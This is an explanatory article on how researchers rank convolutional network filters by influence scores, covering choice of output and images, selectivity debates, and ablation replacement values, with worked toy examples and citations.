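# Ranking convolutional filters by influence and inspecting the top ten

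## Filters, influence and importance

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that makes predictions from an image, a stretch of DNA or some other grid of numbers. Each of its convolutional layers contains many small learned pattern detectors called filters (papers also call them channels, units or kernels). A large network has thousands of filters, so researchers commonly rank them and study only the top few, often ten. The ranking uses an influence score, which measures how much each filter affects a chosen output. This practice assumes that a filter with a high score matters to how the network works. Whether it does depends on how the researcher computed the score and on what "matters" means.

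### From pixels to class scores

A filter is a small block of numbers, called weights, that slides along the input. Broderick's MIT lecture slides, *Convolutional Neural Networks*, show this with a one-row image of ten pixels, 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The filter is −1 1 −1.

The network multiplies each of the first three pixels by the filter weight on top of it and adds the results: 0×(−1) + 0×1 + 1×(−1) = −1. It then moves the filter one pixel to the right and repeats the calculation. The eight possible positions give −1, 0, −1, 0, −2, 1, −1, 0. Most networks next apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative number with zero. The only nonzero value left is the 1 at the sixth position, where the filter lies over 0 1 0. So this filter detects a white pixel with black on both sides and doesn't respond to the block of three white pixels.

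That row of eight outputs is the filter's feature map. For a photograph, both the filter and the feature map are two-dimensional. In an example from Princeton University's *Introduction to Machine Learning*, a 3×3 filter moves over a 5×5 image and produces a 3×3 feature map whose first entry is 4. Filters usually also have a bias, a number that the layer adds at every position to make the filter respond more or less easily. With a bias of +1, Broderick's filter responds at four positions instead of one, though still most strongly at the lone pixel. Training sets the weights and biases.

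A real layer has dozens or hundreds of filters side by side, and every filter in the next layer takes in all of their feature maps. Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), in *SUMMIT*, write this step as

$$Y_j = \sum_i X_i * K_i^{(j)}$$

Here $X_i$ is the feature map of filter $i$ in the earlier layer, $K_i^{(j)}$ is the slice of weights that filter $j$ in the later layer applies to that map, and $*$ is the sliding operation from the example above. Filter $j$ convolves each incoming map with its own slice and adds the results into a single new map (bias and ReLU follow as before). This lets a layer build a pattern like "face" out of patterns like "eye" and "fur". The effect of a single filter is hard to trace because its feature map goes straight into a sum with all the others, and the same happens at every later layer.

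The last layers turn the final feature maps into one number per class, called the class score or logit. Stanford's *CS231n Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* describes the whole network as a single differentiable function from raw pixels to class scores. "Differentiable" means that the function's slopes can be computed, and most methods for scoring filters depend on this.

Suppose a network with two classes scores a photograph of a cat 2 for cat and 1 for dog. The standard way to convert these scores into probabilities is the softmax function, which gives 73% and 27%. The loss measures how wrong the network was. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, which here is 0.31. If the cat score had been 4, the loss would have been 0.05.

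A gradient is a slope. If raising one value in a feature map by 0.01 raises the cat score by 0.03, then the gradient of the cat score with respect to that value is 3. Training uses gradients of the loss to decide how to adjust the weights. Filter ranking also uses gradients, because one backward pass through the network computes them for every filter. However, gradients describe the effect of small changes, and removing a filter is often too large a change for them to describe well.

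### Why researchers rank, and in what order they work

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, studied layers containing 5,484 filters in Inception, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, counted 4,224 filters in VGG-16, another much-studied image classifier. To inspect a filter, a person looks at the images that excite it, guesses at the common pattern, and checks the guess. Even at an optimistic five minutes each, the Inception filters would take about 457 hours.

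Filters also act together, so ideally one would score whole sets of them, but there are too many sets to test. Molchanov and colleagues point out that finding the best subset of VGG-16's feature maps by exhaustive search would take 2 to the power of 4,224 evaluations. Scoring filters one at a time is a practical substitute. A short list may be enough, since Dhamdhere and colleagues report that 5 to 10 filters account for Inception's classification of a given image.

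The procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose the output to measure and the inputs to measure it on. The output, or quantity of interest, might be the cat score, the cat score minus the dog score, or the loss. The inputs might be one photograph, all the cat photographs, or the full dataset.
2. Score every filter by a stated formula.
3. Sort the filters by score.
4. Cut the list at some length k. What remains is the top-k list.
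5. Inspect each filter on the list, usually by viewing the images, or parts of images, to which it responds most.
6. Test the resulting description by changing the filter or the input and checking that the output moves as the description predicts.

In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) illustrate the first five steps. To find out how VGG-16 distinguishes sports cars from convertibles, they used the network's output for "sports car" minus its output for "convertible" as the quantity of interest. They scored the feature maps of one middle layer, took the map with the highest score, and displayed the part of each photograph that activated it. In most photographs this was the top of the car, roughly as one would hope. Inspections tend to end in short descriptions of this kind. Dhamdhere and colleagues, for example, describe one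 Inception filter as highlighting glare and another as highlighting red regions.

### Four things "important" can mean

People say that a filter is important and mean at least four different things by it.

A filter's importance can mean four things. The first is its effect on a measured output, which is how much the class score or the loss changes when the filter's feature map changes. Most influence scores measure or estimate this. The second is the information the filter carries about the task, which is how well one could guess the right answer from its feature map alone. A filter can carry such information even if the rest of the network doesn't use it. The third is replaceability, which is how well other filters can make up for its removal. The fourth is the filter's role in the computation, which is what it contributes to the steps by which the network reaches its output. People who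 inspect filters usually want to know the role, which is the hardest of the four to express as a number.

A made-up cat detector with four filters is enough to pull these apart. Treat each feature map as a single number:

- Filter A detects whiskers. Its output is 1 on cat pictures and 0 on all others.
- Filter B also detects whiskers, slightly less well. Its output is 0.9 on cat pictures and 0 on all others.
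- Filter C has an output of 1 on every picture, cat or not.
- Filter D detects pointed ears. Its output is 5 on cat pictures and 0 on all others, but the later layers give it a weight of zero.

The cat score is 4 × (the larger of A and B) + 3 × C − 3, and the network's answer is "cat" if the score is above 2. Cat pictures therefore score 4 and all other pictures score 0. Setting each filter's output to zero in turn shows how that filter affects the result for a cat picture.

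| Filter | Drop in cat score when removed | Information about "cat" | Can another filter supply it? | Role in the computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (whiskers) | 0.4 | complete | yes, B | supplies the evidence that decides the answer |
| B (whiskers) | 0 | complete | yes, A | stands in when A is missing |
| C (always on) | 3 | none | no | adds the same amount to every score |
| D (ears) | 0 | complete | nothing to supply | none |

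Filter C has by far the largest effect. Without it, the cat score falls to 1 and the network misses every cat. Yet C carries no information about cats, so inspecting it would not show how the network recognises them. Filter A recognises cats, but removing it alone has little effect because B compensates. Removing both A and B drops the score to 0. D looks like an excellent cat detector if one checks only what it responds to, but removing it changes none of the network's answers.

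Trained networks are messier, but the same gaps turn up in them. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2026 paper on steering networks by turning filters up or down, describes *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026)

 experiments in which one filter, number 81, responded both to dogs (selectivity 0.92) and to cats (0.31). Anyone who picks filter 81 as a cat filter and amplifies it strengthens the dog classification more than the cat one. Choosing filters by selectivity alone gave a success rate of 58.9%, and adding the rule that the target class must be the filter's strongest response raised it to 76.3%. Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, measured task information and replaceability separately in three image classifiers and found the two only weakly aligned. Something similar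 happens outside convolutional networks. In a vision transformer, *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports that activations represent the class better and better with depth, while the components that actually drive the classification drift away from the most active ones.

### Three origins and several formulas

Some of the confusion is historical, because filter ranking grew up in three places with different aims.

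The oldest use of importance scores is pruning, which deletes parts of a network to make it smaller and faster. Optimal Brain Damage, a method from 1990, estimated how much deleting an individual weight would change the loss. Molchanov and colleagues scored whole feature maps, deleted the one with the lowest score, retrained the network briefly, and repeated the process, so they needed the ranking to be reliable at the bottom. If filter B in a cat detector can compensate for the loss of filter A, A is a good candidate for pruning, but someone trying to understand the detector would be wrong to discard it.

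Biologists ranked filters to answer a different question, which was which DNA patterns matter. *Basset* (2016) is a network that takes 600 letters of DNA and predicts whether proteins can access that stretch in each of 164 cell types. Each of the 300 filters in its first layer can learn a motif, a short pattern that is often the binding site of a protein. Biologists had already catalogued many motifs by experiment, so they could compare a high-ranking filter with the known ones.

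In interpretability research, the ranking determines which filters a person inspects. Hohman and colleagues built *SUMMIT* to show which filters respond most to a class and how they connect from layer to layer. They used it to find that Inception's recognition of the tench, a fish, depends on a feature for hands holding fish. Researchers still rank filters before inspecting them. *LLEXICORP* (2025) starts from a list of the most relevant filters for an image and a class, each with a relevance score and a set of example images. *REACH* (2026) ranks the 256 filters in each block of a network for wireless communication with vehicles.

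These works compute different quantities, even where they use the same word. Leino and colleagues define influence as the gradient of the quantity of interest with respect to a unit, averaged over the chosen inputs. In *Basset*, it is the sum of the squared changes in the 164 predictions when a filter's output is fixed at its mean. Hohman and colleagues use the word for the effect of one filter on another in the next layer, measured as the largest value in the map that the earlier filter contributes, so their measure does not use the class score. *REACH* multiplies the size of the activation by the size of the gradient, averages over examples and positions, and calls the result relevance.

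A ranking can't be interpreted without its formula, because the choice of formula can change the whole list. On cat pictures, the average gradient puts filter A of the made-up detector first, with a score of 4 to C's 3. Setting outputs to zero puts C first, and ranking by activation puts D first, even though D does nothing. Replacing C's output with its mean instead of zero moves C from first place to joint last, because C's output is always the same and the replacement changes nothing.

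## Choosing the output and the images to score against

The ranking depends partly on the output and images that researchers choose before they compute any scores. Two researchers can apply the same formula to the same network and get different top tens if one measures the cat score on cat photographs and the other measures accuracy on the whole dataset.

### The quantity and the distribution of interest

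Leino and colleagues pair the quantity of interest with a distribution of interest, which is the set of inputs one averages over, with a weight for each. To define influence, they cut the network at a layer. The part before the cut, $h$, turns an image $x$ into the values $z$ at that layer, and the part after it, $g$, turns those values into the quantity of interest $f$. The influence of the value $z_j$ is then

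$$\chi_j(f,P) = \int \left.\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\right|_{h(x)} P(x)\,dx$$

This is the averaged gradient mentioned earlier, with each image weighted by $P(x)$. For 100 equally weighted photographs, it is the sum of their gradients divided by 100. A feature map contains many such values, so scoring a whole filter takes one more step, such as averaging over positions.

They also prove that only this formula satisfies a short list of conditions. One condition is that in a linear model the influence of an input equals its coefficient. Another is that mixing two sets of images mixes the influences in the same proportions. Under this second condition, a value with a slope of 5 on one class in a thousand and 0 on all the others gets an influence of 0.005 over the full dataset. The proof doesn't determine $f$ and $P$, so the researcher still has to choose them.

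Their comparison of sports cars with convertibles shows how much the quantity of interest matters. On one photograph, using the probability of "sports car" minus that of "convertible" again led them to the car's top. When they used the probability of "sports car" alone, with the same photograph, layer and formula, the top two filters highlighted the wheel and the side. Wheels are evidence for both classes, so they mostly cancel in the subtraction. The paper illustrates this on a few pictures and does not count how often it works.

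Comparisons in language models work the same way. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses experiments that copy internal values from a run on one prompt into a run on another. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, the experiment finds the parts of the model that handle the difference between the two leaders, but misses the parts that work out that the answer is a country, because both prompts need them equally.

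### Five outputs for the same filter

Suppose that removing a filter (here, setting its feature map to zero) lowers the cat score by 2 and does not change the dog score. The table shows the effect on three cat photographs in a network with only those two classes.

| Quantity of interest | Unsure and right (cat 2, dog 1) | Sure and right (cat 7, dog 1) | Sure and wrong (cat 1, dog 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
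| Fall in cat score | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fall in cat score minus dog score | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fall in probability of "cat" | 46 points | 1.6 points | 0.2 points |
| Rise in loss | 1.00 | 0.016 | 2.00 |
| Correct answers lost | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An average of probabilities depends mostly on photographs where the network is undecided, while an average of losses gives the most weight to photographs it gets wrong. Accuracy changes only when the network's answer to a photograph switches between right and wrong.

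The outputs in the top two rows can rank filters differently. Suppose a filter adds 3 to both class scores. Removing it leaves the first photograph with scores of −1 for cat and −2 for dog. The cat score has fallen by 3, so a ranking by class score would put this filter above the one in the table. But the difference, the probability, the loss and the answer are all unchanged, since softmax depends only on differences between scores.

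Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, make the general point that adding the same function of the input to every class score changes each score's slope by the slope of that function, but leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a convolutional classifier altered in this way and tested with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients at the feature maps to highlight the part of an image behind a decision (here, a soccer ball). The alteration badly distorted the heatmaps when Grad-CAM used class scores but did not change them when it used probabilities.

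These alterations are deliberate, and Srinivas and Fleuret note that class-score gradients in ordinary networks look sensible. But the loss doesn't penalize a term shared by all the class scores, so an output that cancels this term is safer.

Subtracting one class score from another does cancel it. The result also has a simple meaning, because it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities: for the first photograph, ln(0.73/0.27) = 1, which is 2 − 1. In a network with 1,000 classes, though, one has to pick a rival class. The loss avoids this by comparing the right class with all of them. If $s_c$ is the score of the right class, $s_j$ and $p_j$ are the score and probability of class $j$, and $z$ is a value in a feature map, then

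$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial z} = -\sum_j p_j\,\frac{\partial (s_c - s_j)}{\partial z}$$

The gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of all the score differences, with the most probable rival classes weighted most heavily. The gradient of the right class's probability is the same sum multiplied by $p_c$, with the sign reversed, so on a single image both gradients rank the filters by magnitude in the same order. The rankings can differ only after averaging over images, because $p_c$ varies from image to image.

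This fits the preliminary tests in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), where log-probabilities and probabilities gave noticeably different results in only a few cases. The paper favours probabilities over class scores because the usual training loss compares probabilities with the right answers.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) argues that probability has a weakness too, because it can overlook components that work against the right answer. Based on the table, this may be because a probability that starts near zero has almost no room to fall. The paper also reports an experiment on the language model GPT-2 XL in which the last word-piece of a sentence's subject stood out by a ratio of 4.33 when the metric was probability, but only 1.22 when it was the difference of two scores.

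Loss is also better suited to small changes, and accuracy to large ones. In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020), deleting one unit changed the loss by about 0.5%, which is enough to compare units. Deleting many at once changed it by more than 1,000%, and the researchers switched to top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among the network's five best guesses. With a single filter, the usual problem is that accuracy may not change at all.

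Readers can't always tell which output a paper used. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) says that work on attribution (assigning credit for an output to parts of the input or network) generally fails to distinguish class scores from probabilities.

### Which images, and how to average them

Ranking filters on one photograph shows which ones influenced a single decision. Ranking them on all the photographs of a class shows which ones the network usually relies on for that class, and ranking them on the full dataset shows which ones matter in general.

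A class average may not describe individual photographs well. Leino and colleagues tested this on five randomly chosen classes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They switched off units in VGG-16 in order of influence, computed either for each image or for the whole class. The output fell almost as fast with the class order as with the image order. When they did the same with pixels, the class order did much worse, presumably because a car can appear anywhere in a photograph. The result for units is encouraging for class rankings, but those units came from a fully connected layer near the output, not a convolutional one.

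"All the sports cars" can also mean either the photographs that show sports cars or those that the network labels as sports cars. Leino and colleagues displayed photographs that VGG-16 had labelled as sports cars. This set leaves out the sports cars that the network missed, so it can't explain the misses.

Averaging over the full dataset hides filters that matter only for rare classes. In the made-up cat detector, removing whisker filter A lowers the output by 0.4 on a cat picture and has no effect on any other picture. If one picture in a thousand shows a cat, filter A's average effect is 0.0004. Filter C, which is always on, still scores 3.

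The sign of the effect also matters. For example, one could take three filters and record how far removing them lowers the class score on each of 20 images.

| Effect on the 20 images | Signed average | Average size | Average square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on every image | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| 2 on ten images, −2 on the other ten | 0 | **2** | 4 |
| 10 on one image, 0 on the rest | 0.5 | 0.5 | **5** |

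The way effects are averaged across images can change which filter ranks first. A signed average finds filters that consistently support the output, but positive and negative effects cancel. Averaging the absolute sizes counts both, and averaging the squares favours filters with a few large effects. The influence measure in *Basset*, the DNA network, uses squares, while Leino and colleagues use the signed average. When they built reduced "expert" classifiers from the most influential units, they picked the most positive and the most negative units separately, which preserves the direction of each effect. With absolute sizes or squares, random errors don't cancel, so even a filter with no real effect scores above zero.

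### Overall accuracy and class accuracy

In *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression*, Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2017) scored filters by classification accuracy reduction (CAR), which is the network's accuracy minus its accuracy without the filter. They also defined a class version, CAR$^c$, which uses only images of class $c$. Either can be negative, since removing a filter sometimes improves accuracy. If every class has the same number of images, CAR is the average of the CAR$^c$ values.

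Averaging the accuracy drop over images from every class can reverse the ranking that a single class would give. Suppose there are 1,000 classes with 50 images each. Removing a specialist filter lowers accuracy by 40 points on only one class, while removing a generalist filter lowers it by 0.1 points on every class. The specialist ranks higher on its own class, but its average drop is 0.04 points, so it ranks below the generalist overall.

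- The specialist loses 40% of 50 images, which is 20 images, or 0.04 points of overall accuracy.
- The generalist loses 0.1% of 50,000 images, which is 50 images, or 0.1 points of overall accuracy.

Overall accuracy ranks the generalist first, by a factor of 2.5. Ranking by the largest loss in any one class puts the specialist first by a wide margin. (No class can really lose 0.1 points, as that would be a twentieth of an image. In practice the generalist might lose one image in each of 50 classes, and each of those classes would show a drop of 2 points.)

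Abbasi-Asl and Yu used both versions on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Of the first 20 filters they removed from the first layer using overall CAR, 17 were selective for colour, and they concluded that shape often matters more than colour for recognising objects. Overall CAR doesn't show whether a few classes depend on colour. They used CAR$^c$ to describe individual filters. One filter in the fifth layer mattered most to classes such as steep arch bridges and soup bowls, and the image patches that activated it most showed smooth elliptical curves.

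*Neuron Shapley* (2020) scores filters by their average contribution across many combinations of filters, and it gives a similar split. Removing the filters that contributed most to one class reduced accuracy on that class and left overall accuracy intact. This result follows partly from the design, because the class lists exclude the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. A filter that serves every class, including the chosen one, therefore can't appear on them.

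### The dispute over selective filters

The choice between overall and class-by-class measures was at the centre of a dispute about class-selective filters, which respond mostly to one class. People who inspect networks like these filters because they are easy to describe. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested whether they matter more than other filters. Their selectivity index is

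$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

where $\mu_{max}$ is the filter's mean activation on the class that excites it most and $\mu_{-max}$ is its mean activation on all other classes. A filter that averages 0.9 on one class and 0.1 on the rest has a selectivity of 0.8.

Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time from three trained networks and measured the loss on test images of all classes. Later papers often describe this measure as overall accuracy. In a small non-convolutional network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective filters tended to do less damage. Most of this correlation came from the early layers,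 and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective filters again did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues warned that trying to understand networks through their highly selective units may be misleading.

The experiment shows that selectivity is a poor guide to a filter's effect on the loss over all classes. But that loss puts filters that respond to a single class at a disadvantage. Removing a filter that responds only to cats can change the output only on cat pictures, which make up a tenth of CIFAR-10. A single ImageNet class makes up a thousandth of its dataset.

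Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied by measuring accuracy on each class separately. They trained AlexNet and ResNet18, a newer 18-layer network, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of scenes in 365 classes, then removed filters one at a time. Removing an AlexNet filter that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy on Places from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Each class had 200 test images, so the network misclassified about 76 more images in those two classes, compared with a net increase of roughly 146 across all 73,000. Removing a waterfall filter lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the filters in the last convolutional layer, removing the filter lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

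Like Morcos and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues found that removing more selective filters reduced overall accuracy less. But when they measured the largest drop in accuracy for any one class, removing more selective filters did more damage.

The largest of 365 measured drops will tend to look big by luck alone, particularly in ImageNet, where each class had 50 test images and one image changes accuracy by 2 percentage points. As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed random mixtures of filters instead of single filters and took the largest class drop in the same way. Single filters produced larger drops, so luck doesn't explain the whole effect.

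In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ranked filters on training images, then used other images to measure how much accuracy fell when they removed the top filters. They tested how well VGG-16 distinguished ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Removing the 20 most important of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer reduced accuracy on this task from 81.4% to 53.5%, but accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

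The class a filter responds to most strongly isn't reliably the class that depends on it most. Zhou and colleagues used each filter's selectivity for every class to predict which class its removal would damage most. They were right for 38% of filters, which is far better than guessing among 365 classes.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, objected to removal experiments on both sides, because such experiments can miss filters that have a stand-in, like the two whisker filters. They changed selectivity during training instead, by adding a term to the loss:

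$$\text{loss} = \text{usual loss} - \alpha \times \text{mean selectivity}$$

A negative $\alpha$ lowers selectivity and a positive one raises it. In ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, an $\alpha$ of −1 cut mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network lost only about 2 points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of about 20. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy in every network they tried. They also checked whether the selectivity had merely shifted into combinations of filters, and found that it had fallen there too.

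This is good evidence that image classifiers don't need highly selective filters. It shows little about whether an ordinary trained network uses the ones it has, because a network trained with the extra term may solve the task differently. The result also doesn't contradict the class-by-class drops, because it concerns overall accuracy.

Later work found that the answer depends on the layer and the stage of training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023), which Leavitt and Morcos co-wrote, studied a 50-layer network on ImageNet. In the early and middle parts of the trained network, removing filters in random order hurt overall accuracy more than removing the most selective ones first. In the last part, removing the most selective ones first hurt more. Suppressing selectivity in the early and middle parts from the start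 of training damaged the final network, but starting after one pass through the data did little harm.

More recent experiments on other kinds of network also find uneven effects across classes. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found that switching off 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz in an audio model improved its accuracy on country and pop. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* found that removing groups of activations associated with a target class from the deeper half of a vision transformer hurt other classes more than the target class, so measuring only the target class would have missed most of the damage.

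### A rule for choosing

A suitable output changes if the behaviour in question changes, and otherwise varies as little as possible. Once the output is chosen, suitable images are those on which the behaviour occurs.

| Question | Output | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the network call this photograph a sports car? | Log-probability of "sports car" | That photograph |
| How does it tell sports cars from convertibles? | Difference of the two class scores | Photographs of both classes |
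| What does it rely on to recognise sports cars? | Loss or accuracy on that class, with the other classes checked for side effects | All sports cars, including those it misses |
| Which filters matter to its performance as a whole? | Loss over all classes | The full dataset |
| Which filters are specialists? | Accuracy for each class separately | Many images per class, with a second set to confirm the largest drops |

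For the first three questions, a signed average shows which filters help and which hurt. If a filter might help on some images and hurt on others, it is useful to also rank the filters by average absolute value and compare the two lists.

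## Scoring a filter by removing it

Once the output and the images are chosen, the most direct way to score a filter is to remove it and see how the output changes, which is called ablation. In practice, researchers overwrite the filter's feature map, and the replacement value can determine whether the filter ranks first or last.

### The procedure and its cost

For an output $f$, images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and a replacement value $a$, the ablation score of filter $j$ is

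$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(x_i) - f(x_i;\,A_j \leftarrow a)\big]$$

where $A_j \leftarrow a$ means that every value in the filter's feature map becomes $a$. If the output is a loss, the two terms swap places, so that a positive score still means that the filter helps. The steps are:

1. Run the network on an image and record the output.
2. Run it again, and overwrite filter $j$'s feature map when the computation reaches its layer.
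3. Let the later layers work with the altered map, and record the change in the output.
4. Repeat for every image and average the changes.
5. Restore the filter and move on to the next one.

Each image needs one normal run, plus one run with each filter removed. A layer of 512 filters and a set of 5,000 images therefore need 5,000 × 513 = 2,565,000 forward passes, which take 43 minutes on hardware that processes 1,000 images a second. Storing the layer's normal feature maps reduces the computation, because only the later layers then have to run again. VGG-19, a 19-layer relative of VGG-16, has 5,504 filters according to *Where do Models go Wrong?* (2021), so testing the whole network on the same images would take about 27.5 million passes, or 7.6 hours at the same speed. Removing every filter in turn is therefore slow but feasible, and the faster gradient estimates are mostly a convenience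 at this scale.

Removing several filters in sequence lowers accuracy more than removing one. Zhou and colleagues removed the filter whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class, rescored the remaining filters without it, and repeated the process. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, removing five filters lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen filters had almost no effect. Luck probably inflates these figures a little, as it does the largest class drops, but it is very unlikely to account for a 40-point drop.

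### What to put in the filter's place

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero, the obvious replacement, is arbitrary to a model because nothing in training makes it neutral. Researchers have tried several other replacements, and each gives the score a different meaning.

| Replacement | What the score measures | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The effect of silencing the filter everywhere | Zero may be far from the filter's usual values |
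| The filter's mean | The effect of losing its variation while keeping its usual level | The filter may never actually output its mean |
| Its value on a random other image | The effect of receiving information about the wrong image | The replacement misleads later layers as well as depriving them |
| Its value on a matched image | The filter's part in the difference between the two images | Someone has to make the matched images |
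| The constant that harms performance least | The damage that no constant could avoid | One has to search for the constant |

A matched image might be the same street scene with the cat painted out. Some researchers add random noise to the filter's output instead, which removes only part of its information.

Setting a filter to zero can give a very different score from setting it to its mean. Suppose filter $f$ outputs 3 on every image, and a unit in the next layer computes $\max(0, s + f - 3)$, where $s$ is a signal between 0 and 1. Normally $f$ cancels the −3, and the unit outputs $s$. Setting $f$ to zero leaves $\max(0, s - 3)$, which is 0 for every $s$. Setting $f$ to its mean, which is 3, doesn't change the unit's output.

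To get a ranking, let $s$ be the sum of the outputs of two other filters, $g_1$ and $g_2$, whose outputs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.5. The table gives the average size of the change in the unit's output.

| Filter | Usual output | Zero | Mean | Value on another image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | always 3 | **0.5** | 0 | 0 |
| $g_1$ | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | **0.125** | **0.167** |
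| $g_2$ | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | **0.125** | **0.167** |

Filter $f$ ranks first when it is replaced with zero and last with the other two replacements. The always-on filter in the cat detector also changed rank, but it only added a fixed amount to the score. Here, zeroing $f$ erases what two other filters detected, and an experimenter who saw the damage could easily conclude that $f$ detects the signal.

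Neither ranking is wrong. The unit needs something to cancel the −3, but a change to the bias can do that as well as a filter can. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) describes how to remove a constant unit without changing the network's output. The method calculates what the constant contributes to the next layer and adds it to that layer's bias. In the example, the bias changes from −3 to 0, and the unit computes max(0, $s$) without $f$. In a convolutional layer, this can be slightly off at the edges of the image, where the sliding filter covers padding. Pruning methods still use this technique. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) removes the units whose outputs vary least and adds their mean contribution to the next layer's bias.

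A little algebra shows what the replacements have in common. Suppose the output depends on a filter's value in a straight line with slope $w$, and the value has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across images. The average squared change in the output is then

- $w^2(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$ with zero,
- $w^2\sigma^2$ with the mean,
- $2w^2\sigma^2$ with the value from a random other image.

If the network's output is linear in a filter's activation, replacing the activation with zero gives a score that mixes the filter's usual level with its variation. The other two replacements give scores that depend only on the variation, so they rank filters identically. Their rankings can differ only when the network is nonlinear, as it is with a ReLU. In the linear case, mean replacement gives a signed average change of exactly zero for every filter, because the rises and falls cancel. Mean replacement therefore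 needs absolute or squared changes (as in *Basset*), or a loss.

### Where zero is, and what later layers do with it

"Set the filter to zero" can mean inserting zeros at any of several places in the network. The convolution produces a number, the layer adds a bias, many networks then apply batch normalisation, and a ReLU follows. Batch normalisation subtracts the filter's average output, recorded during training, divides by its spread, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. *Domino Saliency Metrics* (2022) notes that a ReLU or pooling layer keeps a map of zeros at zero, but a bias or batch normalisation layer may not.

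If a filter has a recorded average of −4, a spread of 2, a scale of 1 and an offset of 0.5, zeroing the output of its convolution does not remove it, because batch normalisation turns the zero into (0 + 4)/2 + 0.5 = 2.5. The filter then outputs 2.5 at every position, five times its response to an average input. Zhou and colleagues ablated filters by setting their weights and bias to zero, which makes a filter's output zero if only a ReLU follows. With batch normalisation in between, one also has to zero the scale and the offset. It is simpler to overwrite the feature map after the ReLU, just before the next layer.

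At that point zero is arguably the more neutral value, because a feature map is zero wherever the filter finds nothing. Morcos and colleagues found that replacing units with their mean did more damage than replacing them with zero, and used zero in all their ablations. In the algebra above, by contrast, the mean always did less damage. One guess at the reason for the difference is that mean replacement affects more images. Suppose a filter outputs 10 on one image in ten and 0 on the rest. Zeroing it affects only that one image. Its mean is 1, so mean replacement affects all ten, and on nine of them it adds a faint sign of a pattern that isn't there. The average squared change is still slightly smaller with the mean (9 against 10), but mean replacement may cause more wrong answers, especially when many such filters are removed together, as they were in that study.

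In experiments, networks trained with batch normalisation consistently withstood the removal of many filters better than networks trained without it. So a drop of 2 points may be large in one network and small in another, even if both perform the same task.

A replacement can also give later layers inputs outside the range they received in training. Suppose that another unit in the example computes $\max(0, 2 - f)$. If $f$ was 3 throughout training, this unit always output 0, so the training examples had no effect on the weights leading out of it, and those weights could have any value. Zeroing $f$ makes the unit output 2 on every image. If its weight on the dog score is 4, that score rises by 8. The ablation score then includes the contribution of a weight that has no effect when the network runs normally.

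In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways a replacement does harm. Deletion removes the information the filter carried about the image. Spoofing inserts false information, so later layers process the image as if it were a different one, or unlike anything in training. Their example is a model that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If that information is deleted, the model can do no better than assign each class 50%, for a loss of 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the model assigns 100% to the wrong class and the loss is infinite.

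The other units in a layer usually determine a unit's value almost completely, so nearly every replacement creates a combination that the network has never processed. Requiring replacements to keep the network within its usual range would therefore rule out almost all of them. A replacement should be judged by whether later layers respond to the combination as if it were evidence.

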